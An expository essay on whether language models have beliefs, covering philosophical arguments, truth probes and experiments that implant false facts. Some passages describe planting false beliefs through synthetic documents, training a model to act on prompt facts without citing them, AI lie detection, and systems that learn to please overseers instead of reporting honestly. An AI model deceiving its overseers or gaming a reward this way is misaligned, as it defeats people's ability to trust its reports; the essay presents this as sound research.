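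Some critics reply that the mathematics depends on interpretation as well. Oron Shagrir describes a device with two inputs and one output, each at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The device computes "and" if the middle voltage counts as 0, like the low one, and "or" if it counts as 1, like the high one. Shagrir argues that what the device represents helps determine which of these functions it computes, so a theorist can't identify the function first and add the content later. Egan could reply that the next part of the mechanism settles which function it is if that part responds to high voltages and treats the other two alike. This would work for many devices, but not where different parts of the mechanism divide the voltages differently.

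Other critics argue that a gloss cannot account for mistakes. An animal might stop at a dark shadow as if it were the edge of a drop. The mechanism has computed the differences correctly, so the error appears only when one adds that the mechanism represents edges. Egan can accept that the animal has made a mistake, since the gloss is meant to describe how well the mechanism serves the animal in its surroundings. But an animal that keeps stopping at shadows loses time and food whether or not any theorist describes it, which is a reason to think that its error is not just part of a gloss. A prime tester that returns 1 for 9 has no comparable loss.

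## Arguments for and against belief in language models

A language model by itself computes a function, as the prime tester does. The best-known argument against attributing beliefs to language models starts from this fact. Murray Shanahan, an artificial intelligence researcher at Imperial College London, made the argument in *Talking about Large Language Models*, which he circulated in 2022 and published in 2024.

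### The argument from the function computed

Shanahan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model on its own is a function from sequences of tokens to probabilities for the next token.
2. These probabilities concern which words tend to follow which in human writing, and not whether what the words say is true.
3. Only a system that can distinguish truth from falsehood has beliefs in the full sense.
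4. The model on its own cannot do this.
5. The model on its own therefore has no beliefs in the full sense.

Shanahan supports the second premise with three prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". A reader sees a historical fact, a fact about a novel and a line of a nursery rhyme, but the model's task each time is to estimate which words are likely to come next. He concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would mean knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

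He supports the fourth premise by pointing out that the model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. He grants that it stores knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopaedia does.

Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that his claim is about the use of words. When a person says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it is appropriate to say that the person believes it, but it may not be appropriate to say this of a language model that outputs the same sentence. Many readers took him to mean that a chatbot is merely a next-token predictor and so could never believe anything, a reading he rejects and regrets having invited.

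How inappropriate it is to attribute belief to a language model depends on what engineers have built around it. A chatbot combines the model with a program that repeatedly samples tokens and takes turns with a user. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a chatbot has beliefs, though he would still answer no for a simple one, which can't go and look when someone asks whether a nearby pot is full of water. He is less cautious about systems that consult websites and correct their answers, take in images, run programs or control a robot. But he names no point at which belief begins, and he has doubts even about robots, because the language models inside them learned from text and not by talking to people in a shared world. Most chatbots in use in 2026 can search the web, read images and run code, so the five-step argument now applies to one component of them.

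This argument also applies to the theorem prover, which can't look at objects either. But we find out whether 17 is prime by calculating rather than looking, and a prover or a chatbot that writes out the divisions has a way of checking the claim. Shanahan treats reasoning as a separate and harder question, because a valid inference is valid whatever it is about. He thinks we can trust a prover's reasoning because its computation follows the steps of the logic, and he thinks nobody has shown this of a language model.

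### Tracking truth in order to predict text

The fourth premise does not follow from the first two. Shanahan writes that a model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because she needs those beliefs to make a profit.

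If a pupil has written 17 × 3 = 41 in a marked school exercise, the next words are more likely to be a teacher's correction than if the pupil had written 51. A model that predicts this well for sums that weren't in its training data must somehow detect that 41 is wrong. The premises describe the function that the model computes, whereas Shanahan's remark about mechanisms concerns the algorithm. As with trial division and Wilson's theorem, we can't tell from the function alone which algorithm is running, and some algorithms for predicting text could include working out what is true.

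Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that language models work this way, and they call the question of belief "largely an empirical matter". They cite evolutionary models in which creatures gain nothing from accurate beliefs, or do better without forming beliefs at all. Much of what people write is fiction, advertising or repeated error, and knowing what people usually write helps more in predicting such text than knowing what is true.

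They also leave open whether a model's internal states can be true or false. To predict the tosses of a bent coin, someone might first estimate its bias, which nobody can observe directly. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest finding out which unobserved quantities a language model estimates to predict words, and whether any of them amount to a model of the world.

Their reply removes one of Shanahan's reasons for the fourth premise, but it does not give the model a way to check what it says. How much this matters is debatable. A historian of ancient Rome can't observe the events either, and relies on texts by people who relied on other texts. But the historian can search for an inscription that would settle a disputed date, which a model on its own cannot do.

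### What a model's states are for

Even if a model represents the world accurately, it may still not have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) observe that a belief is correct only if it is true, but that not every representation has this standard. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant, for example, has made no mistake if they aren't one. On their view, a state with some other standard of correctness is not a belief.

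In pre-training, the first phase of its training, a language model learns only to match the probabilities in a large body of text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether its internal states are correct or defective therefore depends only on whether they help with this. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, a model that used it would be working properly. Accurate pictures may usually predict better, but their accuracy is then only a means to prediction. On this argument, a pre-trained model therefore has no beliefs.

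This seems to overlook that a means can have its own standard of success. Evolution favoured hearts that pump only because pumping helps animals survive and breed, but a heart that doesn't pump is still defective. Similarly, training might favour an internal state because it tracks where countries are, and that state would then be failing at its function if it put Burundi north of Rwanda. This would not apply to every state. A state that tracks what flat-earthers write performs its function if it predicts their sentences, even when those sentences are false.

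Hofweber and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about models that have had further training. Companies commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth may become a standard for the model's states, which would make them beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera or pre-training it on text chosen for its truth might have the same effect.

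Shanahan thinks that training on human ratings makes little difference. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. Before this training, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or a crude insult, and afterwards with "well-known politician". He thinks the result is still a model of how human text continues, with the probabilities shifted slightly towards words that raters approve of. He adds that, given geological amounts of time, ratings alone could turn a model that produced random tokens into something like a conventionally trained one. He therefore gives most weight to the finished model, whereas Hofweber and colleagues think the training matters because it determines what the model's states are for.

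Suppose two companies train identical models on the same true text, which one company chose because it was true and the other because it was cheap. Hofweber and colleagues say that the purpose matters, so the first model might have beliefs when the second has none, although both compute the same function by the same algorithm. Dretske's view has a similar consequence for identical circuits sold as rain detectors and as moisture detectors. But the two models will produce the same text in every situation, so a difference in belief between them would not explain any of their behaviour. Anyone who attributes beliefs to explain behaviour therefore has a reason to agree with Shanahan on this point, though not necessarily with his conclusion about the finished product.

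### From next-token probabilities to credences

If some models do have beliefs, one can ask how strong they are. The 0.6 that a model might give "prime" after "17 is a" cannot serve as the answer, since the rest may go to equally correct continuations such as "number". Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether p is the case and comparing two totals. The assent probability, as(p), is the total probability of all the answers that amount to "yes", and the dissent probability, ds(p), is the total for "no". The credence is

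cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that after the question "Is it the case that 17 is prime?" the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "indeed" 0.1 and "no" 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to evasive answers. Then as(p) is 0.6, ds(p) is 0.2, and the credence is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Dividing by 0.8 removes the effect of the evasive answers. Hofweber and colleagues don't count answers such as "I am certain", so that they can ask whether a model's claims of certainty match its credences.

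The definition gives a number for any model and any proposition, whether or not the number measures belief. If people answer "yes" more often than "no" in the training text, a model with no information about p might give "yes" 0.7 of the total both for p and for not-p. The two credences would then add up to 1.4, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues would ask whether those rules apply to the model. A toaster that breaks them is not irrational, because nobody expects toasters to be rational. They say a pre-trained model that breaks them isn't irrational either, because it has to match text that is full of contradictions, but they would fault a model trained for truthfulness. They also restrict the definition to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

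### Beliefs with no separate parts

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon published an argument about neural networks. Its target was human belief, but it also applies to language models. In everyday explanation, beliefs are separate. A person can acquire or lose one while keeping the rest, and one can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, Ann may believe that the corner shop sells bread and that it has a cash machine, but go there today only because of the first.

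Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 coded sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It learned to output a value near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. It also correctly judged sentences outside the 16, including "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". They then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' connection strengths differed throughout, and no identifiable part of the second network stored the extra sentence. By contrast, an engineer could delete "Bob is ahead of Carl" from the reasoner that stored three sentences about a queue and leave the other two unchanged. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them.

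One reply is to look at a network's activations, the temporary patterns that an input produces, instead of its connection strengths. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed out that similar sentences produce similar patterns, which can be told apart and influence the output. But the patterns disappear when the next input arrives, whereas Ann, even while asleep, still believes that the shop sells bread.

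Another reply is that beliefs need not correspond to separate parts of a system. Dennett holds that attributing a belief describes a pattern in what the whole system does, as with the chess program that brings its queen out early. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that a system can have attitudes to propositions without being built around stored sentences. This reply is less convincing for cases like Ann's trip to the shop, where either of two beliefs could explain her action but only one actually did.

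Experiments can show how separate the stored facts are. Chalmers describes one in which researchers altered a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. So researchers can change something close to a single fact, along with some of its consequences, even though no part of the network looks like a sentence. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could name the city when asked about the tower, and the tower when asked about the city.

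### Representation and action

Philosophers who take belief in language models seriously usually require more than stored facts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them, and find good evidence for the representations. Different philosophers have required that a representation carry information, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure similar to that of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five requirements.

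Their main example is a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The probe might have computed the position from a list of moves encoded in the activations, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the network represents the board. The researchers therefore changed the activations to correspond to a different position, and the network's choice of moves changed to suit that position.

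Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. A language model's connection strengths, or weights, normally stay fixed after training. But if a user mentions that the library has closed, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model's activations might therefore be occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, even if the weights are too rigid to be dispositional beliefs, which people keep when they are asleep. Such a model would have beliefs only while it was running.

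Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less clear. They don't count it against models that many act only by producing text, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. Models also behave in games as if they had plans. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played as the one who decides whether to accept. But slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change the output, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. They conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether models believe anything about it.

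Chalmers tries to avoid settling that question first. He wants researchers to be able to explain what an AI system is doing in terms of attitudes to propositions, and ideally to keep a running log of them. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the move as a goal, and makes it. A list of the concepts active in the system would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" would appear on it whether the system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of propositions would not be enough either, because representing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having one as a goal.

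Chalmers therefore proposes generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, whether or not it has beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. The proposal keeps the distinctions an engineer needs, but it sets a low standard. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda in the way that a person who has read it in an atlas does. He thinks that "belief" has several closely related meanings, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal.

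### Whose belief it would be

Attributing beliefs to a chatbot would also require specifying what has them. The candidates are the trained model (a single set of weights), a run of the model in one conversation, and the character that the output presents.

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that the library has closed, while another asks the same chatbot for a quiet place to work. The first conversation continues on the basis that the library is closed, but the second may recommend it. Both runs use the same weights, so if anything believes that the library has closed, it is the first run and not the trained model. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each run might be a separate agent. A run playing chess would then have different interests from one writing poetry, which would explain some of the instability. They also consider the opposite explanation, that the trained model has one stable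 goal, such as pleasing the user, and outputs things it doesn't believe to achieve it.

A model's ability to play characters makes it even harder to tell what it believes. If a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther, the output will include "The Earth is flat". This is no more evidence of the model's beliefs than an actor's lines are of the actor's. Ending the role-play would not settle what the model believes, because the helpful assistant that users normally meet is also a character, produced by training. As Levinstein and Herrmann note, the model may base its response on anything in the prompt, so no prompt can make it answer out of character.

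In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues used the game of twenty questions to illustrate the difference between a character and a system. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and answers yes-or-no questions until the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The system therefore need not have settled on an object at the start, even though the character had one in mind.

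These ambiguities make it hard for researchers to detect lies, since a lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that when a model is told to play a deceptive character, it is unclear whether it is deceiving anyone or only following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes. Suppose a model says that a chemical is dangerous, but in another conversation, after reading an invented safety report in the prompt, says that it is harmless. The second statement looks like a lie but may be an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the prompt in controlled ways to see which explanation predicts the results. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

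Chalmers compares unstable answers with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. Someone who remembers only on some days that an old flatmate's surname was Harris neither clearly believes it nor clearly fails to believe it. Many of a model's answers may be like this, but others hardly vary. If a model names Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded and in every language, even when playing a flat-earther, there is a reasonable case for attributing the belief to the trained model. A belief based on information from a user belongs at most to the run that received the information. The flat-earther's opinions belong to that character, as Sherlock Holmes's belong to Holmes.

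### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Whether a chatbot has beliefs is a separate question from whether its sentences are assertions or mean anything. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a person who has beliefs and desires but knows no French, and who reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. One can ask whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them without doubting that the person has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein also report a suggestion by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen that a model's words may be meaningful because of how the surrounding community uses them, whatever the model's psychology.

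The accounts of assertion give much the same mixed results for chatbots as for the prover. In 2024 the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne examined whether chatbots make assertions and found strong considerations on both sides. Chatbots answer questions, give reasons and withdraw statements when corrected, and people rely on their output. But it is hard to see how a chatbot could take responsibility for a statement.

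Williams and Bayne reject the view that the company asserts things through the chatbot, as a station announcer does through a loudspeaker, because the announcer chooses the words, whereas usually nobody at the company has seen the chatbot's sentence, let alone judged it to be true. They also reject the view that users only pretend that the chatbot asserts things, because it doesn't fit someone who asks about a train and then leaves for the station. They propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, and compare chatbots with young children, who start telling people things before they can take on all the responsibilities of an adult speaker.

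The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models cannot yet perform any speech acts. He holds that using language is nearly always a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions. The last step is the most open to dispute, because it excludes all current kinds of machine, however they behave. Someone who accepts Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about games as a sign of planning will want to know why having intentions also requires being an organism.

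The law has so far held someone other than the chatbot responsible for what it says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. On the commitment view, then, the airline made the assertion, or at least had to answer for it as if it had made it, even though no employee believed it.

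A chatbot might one day have commitments of its own without having beliefs. Companies make assertions in their annual reports, and people hold them to those assertions without supposing that a company has a mind apart from the minds of its staff. Courts and customers could in principle treat a chatbot the same way, for instance by requiring it to be insured against its errors. A language model could also have beliefs without asserting anything. A bank, for example, could use one only to block suspicious payments, without showing anyone any text. If the model represented a payment as fraudulent and blocked it for that reason, a representationalist could say that it believed the payment was fraudulent.

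## Experiments that test language models for beliefs

Economists usually measure how strongly someone believes something by offering bets on it. A bank could not use this method to find out whether its language model represented a payment as fraudulent, because a language model cannot receive its winnings and may not want them, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and restart the model in exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false and use that mark in working out what to output.

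### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that such a representation can meet to varying degrees. The accuracy criterion requires most of what it marks as true to be true, at least on subjects where training should have given the model true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining.

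Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its mark. Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1.

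Uniformity requires the same method of reading the marks to work for cities, numbers, job applicants and any other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that kept track of truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could find out what it believed about a new subject.

The last criterion is use, which requires that the model's output depend on what it marks as true or false. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, and researchers change its activations so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the mark. Such tests are hard to design because the effects of a belief depend on what else the system is doing. For example, a model that aims to mislead also does better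 with true beliefs, but its output will be quite different from an honest model's.

Representationalists have the most reason to require that a model use a representation before it counts as a belief. A representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting anything, like the textbook in the robot's memory that no program ever opened. Most experiments have tested for accuracy, coherence and uniformity, which are easier to measure than use.

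### How a truth probe works

A truth probe, like the probe for the Othello board, sees only a model's activations and has no access to the sentence itself. Researchers begin with a collection of statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token in one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard formula for the probe:

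probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for the statement, μ is the average of these lists over all the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each number in h − μ by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. A statement whose activations, after subtracting the average, were 1.5 and 1 would have a total of 3 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. A statement with −1 and 1 would have a total of −3, which gives about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights, but not the language model, until true statements get values near 1 and false ones near 0. Researchers call the direction defined by the final weights a truth direction, because moving a statement's activations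 along it raises the statement's value.

The researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, used 80 per cent of the statements for training and 20 per cent for testing, and its probes were most accurate in the model's middle layers. An even simpler probe, which subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, also did reasonably well.

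### What a probe may have found instead

A probe can classify well by detecting any feature that correlates with truth in the chosen statements. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained highly accurate probes using statements that contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing.

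In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labelled statements by searching the activations for a representation that behaves coherently, for instance by giving a statement and its negation opposite marks. This method also failed on negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein think the problem is that too many representations are coherent. A representation of what is true in the world of Sherlock Holmes, for example, would also give a statement and its negation opposite marks.

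Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of the model, and their results suggest why negation caused trouble. From the fourth layer on, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other sentences of that form. On negated sentences, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false sentences higher than true ones. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would do the same, since it would give "Paris is not in France" a high score. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple sentences also worked on negated ones.

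In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one subject to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines their results by comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. In one test, the classifier and the probes were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean. The wording classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, while the probes for a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model were each right 97 per cent of the time, so the probes were detecting something that the wording alone does not reveal.

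The same probes did much worse on a test that looks easier. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7 per cent of the time, and the probe for the larger model 55 per cent. A score of 7 per cent is far worse than guessing, and is what one would expect from a probe that detects whether the first number is larger. A larger first number makes a statement true in the training set but false in the test set.

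Probes also have more difficulty detecting truth when the model has to work it out. Poulis and colleagues tested equations such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 and statements about how many cities in a list are in Germany. Probes could detect the truth of these only in later layers than for simple facts, and they transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct also changed the truth direction. "17 is prime" requires calculation unless the model has memorised it, so a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities may work poorly on it.

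Training a probe on negated as well as affirmative sentences helps. *Social Priors* (2026) used a single direction in Qwen3-32B as a probe, fitted it to statements about cities and translations and their negations, and tested it in 15 versions of the model with further training. The probability that a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one was between 94 and 100 per cent, depending on the version. But at a threshold that excluded 99 per cent of false statements, the probe typically recognised only half of the true ones. It is therefore better at ranking statements than at classifying individual statements reliably.

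What a probe learns to detect also depends on how the model behaved in the probe's training data. If researchers train a probe only on conversations in which the model obeys an instruction to answer falsely, the answer the model is about to give is always the opposite of the truth. In those conversations, researchers can't distinguish a probe that detects the planned answer from one that detects the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail for this reason even though a differently trained probe could still detect the truth from the same activations.

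These results are evidence of accuracy, some coherence and, within limits, uniformity. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along such a direction, which is some evidence of use as well. The representationalist's case is strongest where a model's activations contain the right answer but its output does not. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models express confidence, cites experiments by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which this happened. A sceptic can reply that a textbook, which has no beliefs, may also contain a misprint on one page and the right answer on another.

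### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers who use probes usually study what a model already represents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead implanted false facts in models and checked how far the effects spread. The advantage is that the experimenters know exactly what they added and when.

They used 24 false facts, most of them implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them by how plausible the model would find them. The most blatant included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which would mean that doubling the distance makes gravity eight times weaker instead of four. Others were subtler, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest concerned recent events, some from before the model's training data ended and some from after.

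Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and kept the most effective. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that, for instance, the model links baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on documents that treat the claim as true. They generated about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents for each fact, and mixed them with as many ordinary web pages.

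They first tested generality, meaning whether the model used the implanted fact when asked about something else. For the cake fact, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents usually led the model to rely on the false fact, while direct editing did not.

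Prompting also failed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false fact and defended it with details from those documents. Letting the models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

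Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the activations. An ordinary truth probe classified most facts implanted by prompting or synthetic documents as true, and the facts these replaced as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, included 20 others that they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to separate truths from falsehoods, leaving out one fact each time for testing. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from synthetic documents, which were all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

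Synthetic document finetuning worked worst for blatant falsehoods. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist might say that this model is between believing the law and not believing it, since it has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief.

### What the implanted facts show

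These experiments matter most to dispositionalists, because they test many of the ways a belief affects what someone says and does. They also rule out the simpler explanation that a model has only learned a fixed response to one kind of question. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be deceiving its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, if a model had only learned to produce "450°F" when asked about cakes, we wouldn't expect it to give a different figure for a bakery's maintenance budget.

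Slocum and colleagues measured how closely an implanted fact resembles one that the model picked up in ordinary training. The model learned the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F in much the same way as it had learned that they bake at 350°F, but from different documents. A sceptic who says that it has only learned to continue text from a world in which cakes bake at 450°F could therefore say the same about 350°F. If the facts learned in ordinary training are beliefs, many of the implanted ones are too. Someone who denies that a model has any beliefs can accept every result and still deny that the experimenters added one.

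The probes also provide less decisive evidence than they seem to. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe may separate an implanted falsehood from a truth even if the model does not disbelieve the falsehood. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the stricter probes may have picked up traces of this. Conversely, when no probe can detect a falsehood, the model may only represent it as something people often write.

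### Acting a part

Prompting failed, which raises the question of whether a model that plays a character ever comes to represent the character's opinions as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. For each figure, they compared falsehoods the person would have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since both groups are false, a probe that rates the first group higher is responding to something other than whether the claims are true.

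They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, and measured how far training raised the score of the chosen falsehoods. They also gave the model a false claim as its own earlier statement, challenged it, and counted how often it stood by the claim. In a third test, they counted how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

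| Further training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Earlier researchers had found that this kind of narrow harmful training made models malicious more generally. In the models trained this way, the falsehoods whose scores rose most were about history, such as denials of atrocities. These models therefore differ from the role-playing ones in both their training and the claims involved.

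Examples of answers in character made the model identify itself as the historical person 98 per cent of the time, but hardly changed how it represented the person's errors. This fits the comparison with an actor who speaks lines without believing them. The deeper training is harder to classify. The model that received it defended its claims slightly more often than the model with the harmful training, but its probe score rose less than half as much. A dispositionalist and a representationalist could therefore disagree about which model's beliefs had changed more.

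Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements, and acknowledge that the probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. A sceptic could add that the harmful training would have made malicious sentences more likely, so their scores could have risen without the model representing them as true.

### Believing whatever is in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any fact placed in a labelled slot in its prompt as something it knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the slot, then tested it with facts it had not seen in training.

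One of the false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one test, the researchers asked the model for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that took account of climate and altitude. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the false fact and the model never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. The original model often went along with facts placed in the prompt, but nearly always said that they came from there.

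On simple questions, the share of answers that passed this test was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, an average gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase after the first 100. But the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower for false facts from two public datasets. When users pushed back, the model gave up the facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

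The test may miss some beliefs, because a model can cite a source and still believe it. A passenger who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at 9.15" may have no doubt about it. Sutradhar and Roger have a good reason for the rule, since a model that keeps mentioning its prompt may be treating the fact as an instruction. But under this rule, a model could pass just by learning not to mention its source.

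This became a serious problem when Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the prompt. The scores rose, and on some tests came close to those of models trained on a single fact. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model might have improved its score without any change in what it believed.

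Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about training a system to report its beliefs in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a system that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot observe directly. One possible system reports its own best estimate, while another predicts which answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' marks are always right during training, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward, so rewards based on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training produces the honest one. The two systems use different algorithms, however, and may give different answers later, when the developers would be wrong. The proof assumes that the system has beliefs, so it cannot show that language models have any.

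Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely in its output. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. The count was high when the original model processed a false fact, but in their trained model it was as low for false facts as for true ones, both before and after the second stage of training. This is better evidence than the scores, because the training did not directly reward it. Still, not flagging a sentence as false is different from believing it. Someone absorbed in a Sherlock Holmes story can stop thinking of Holmes as fictional without believing that he existed.

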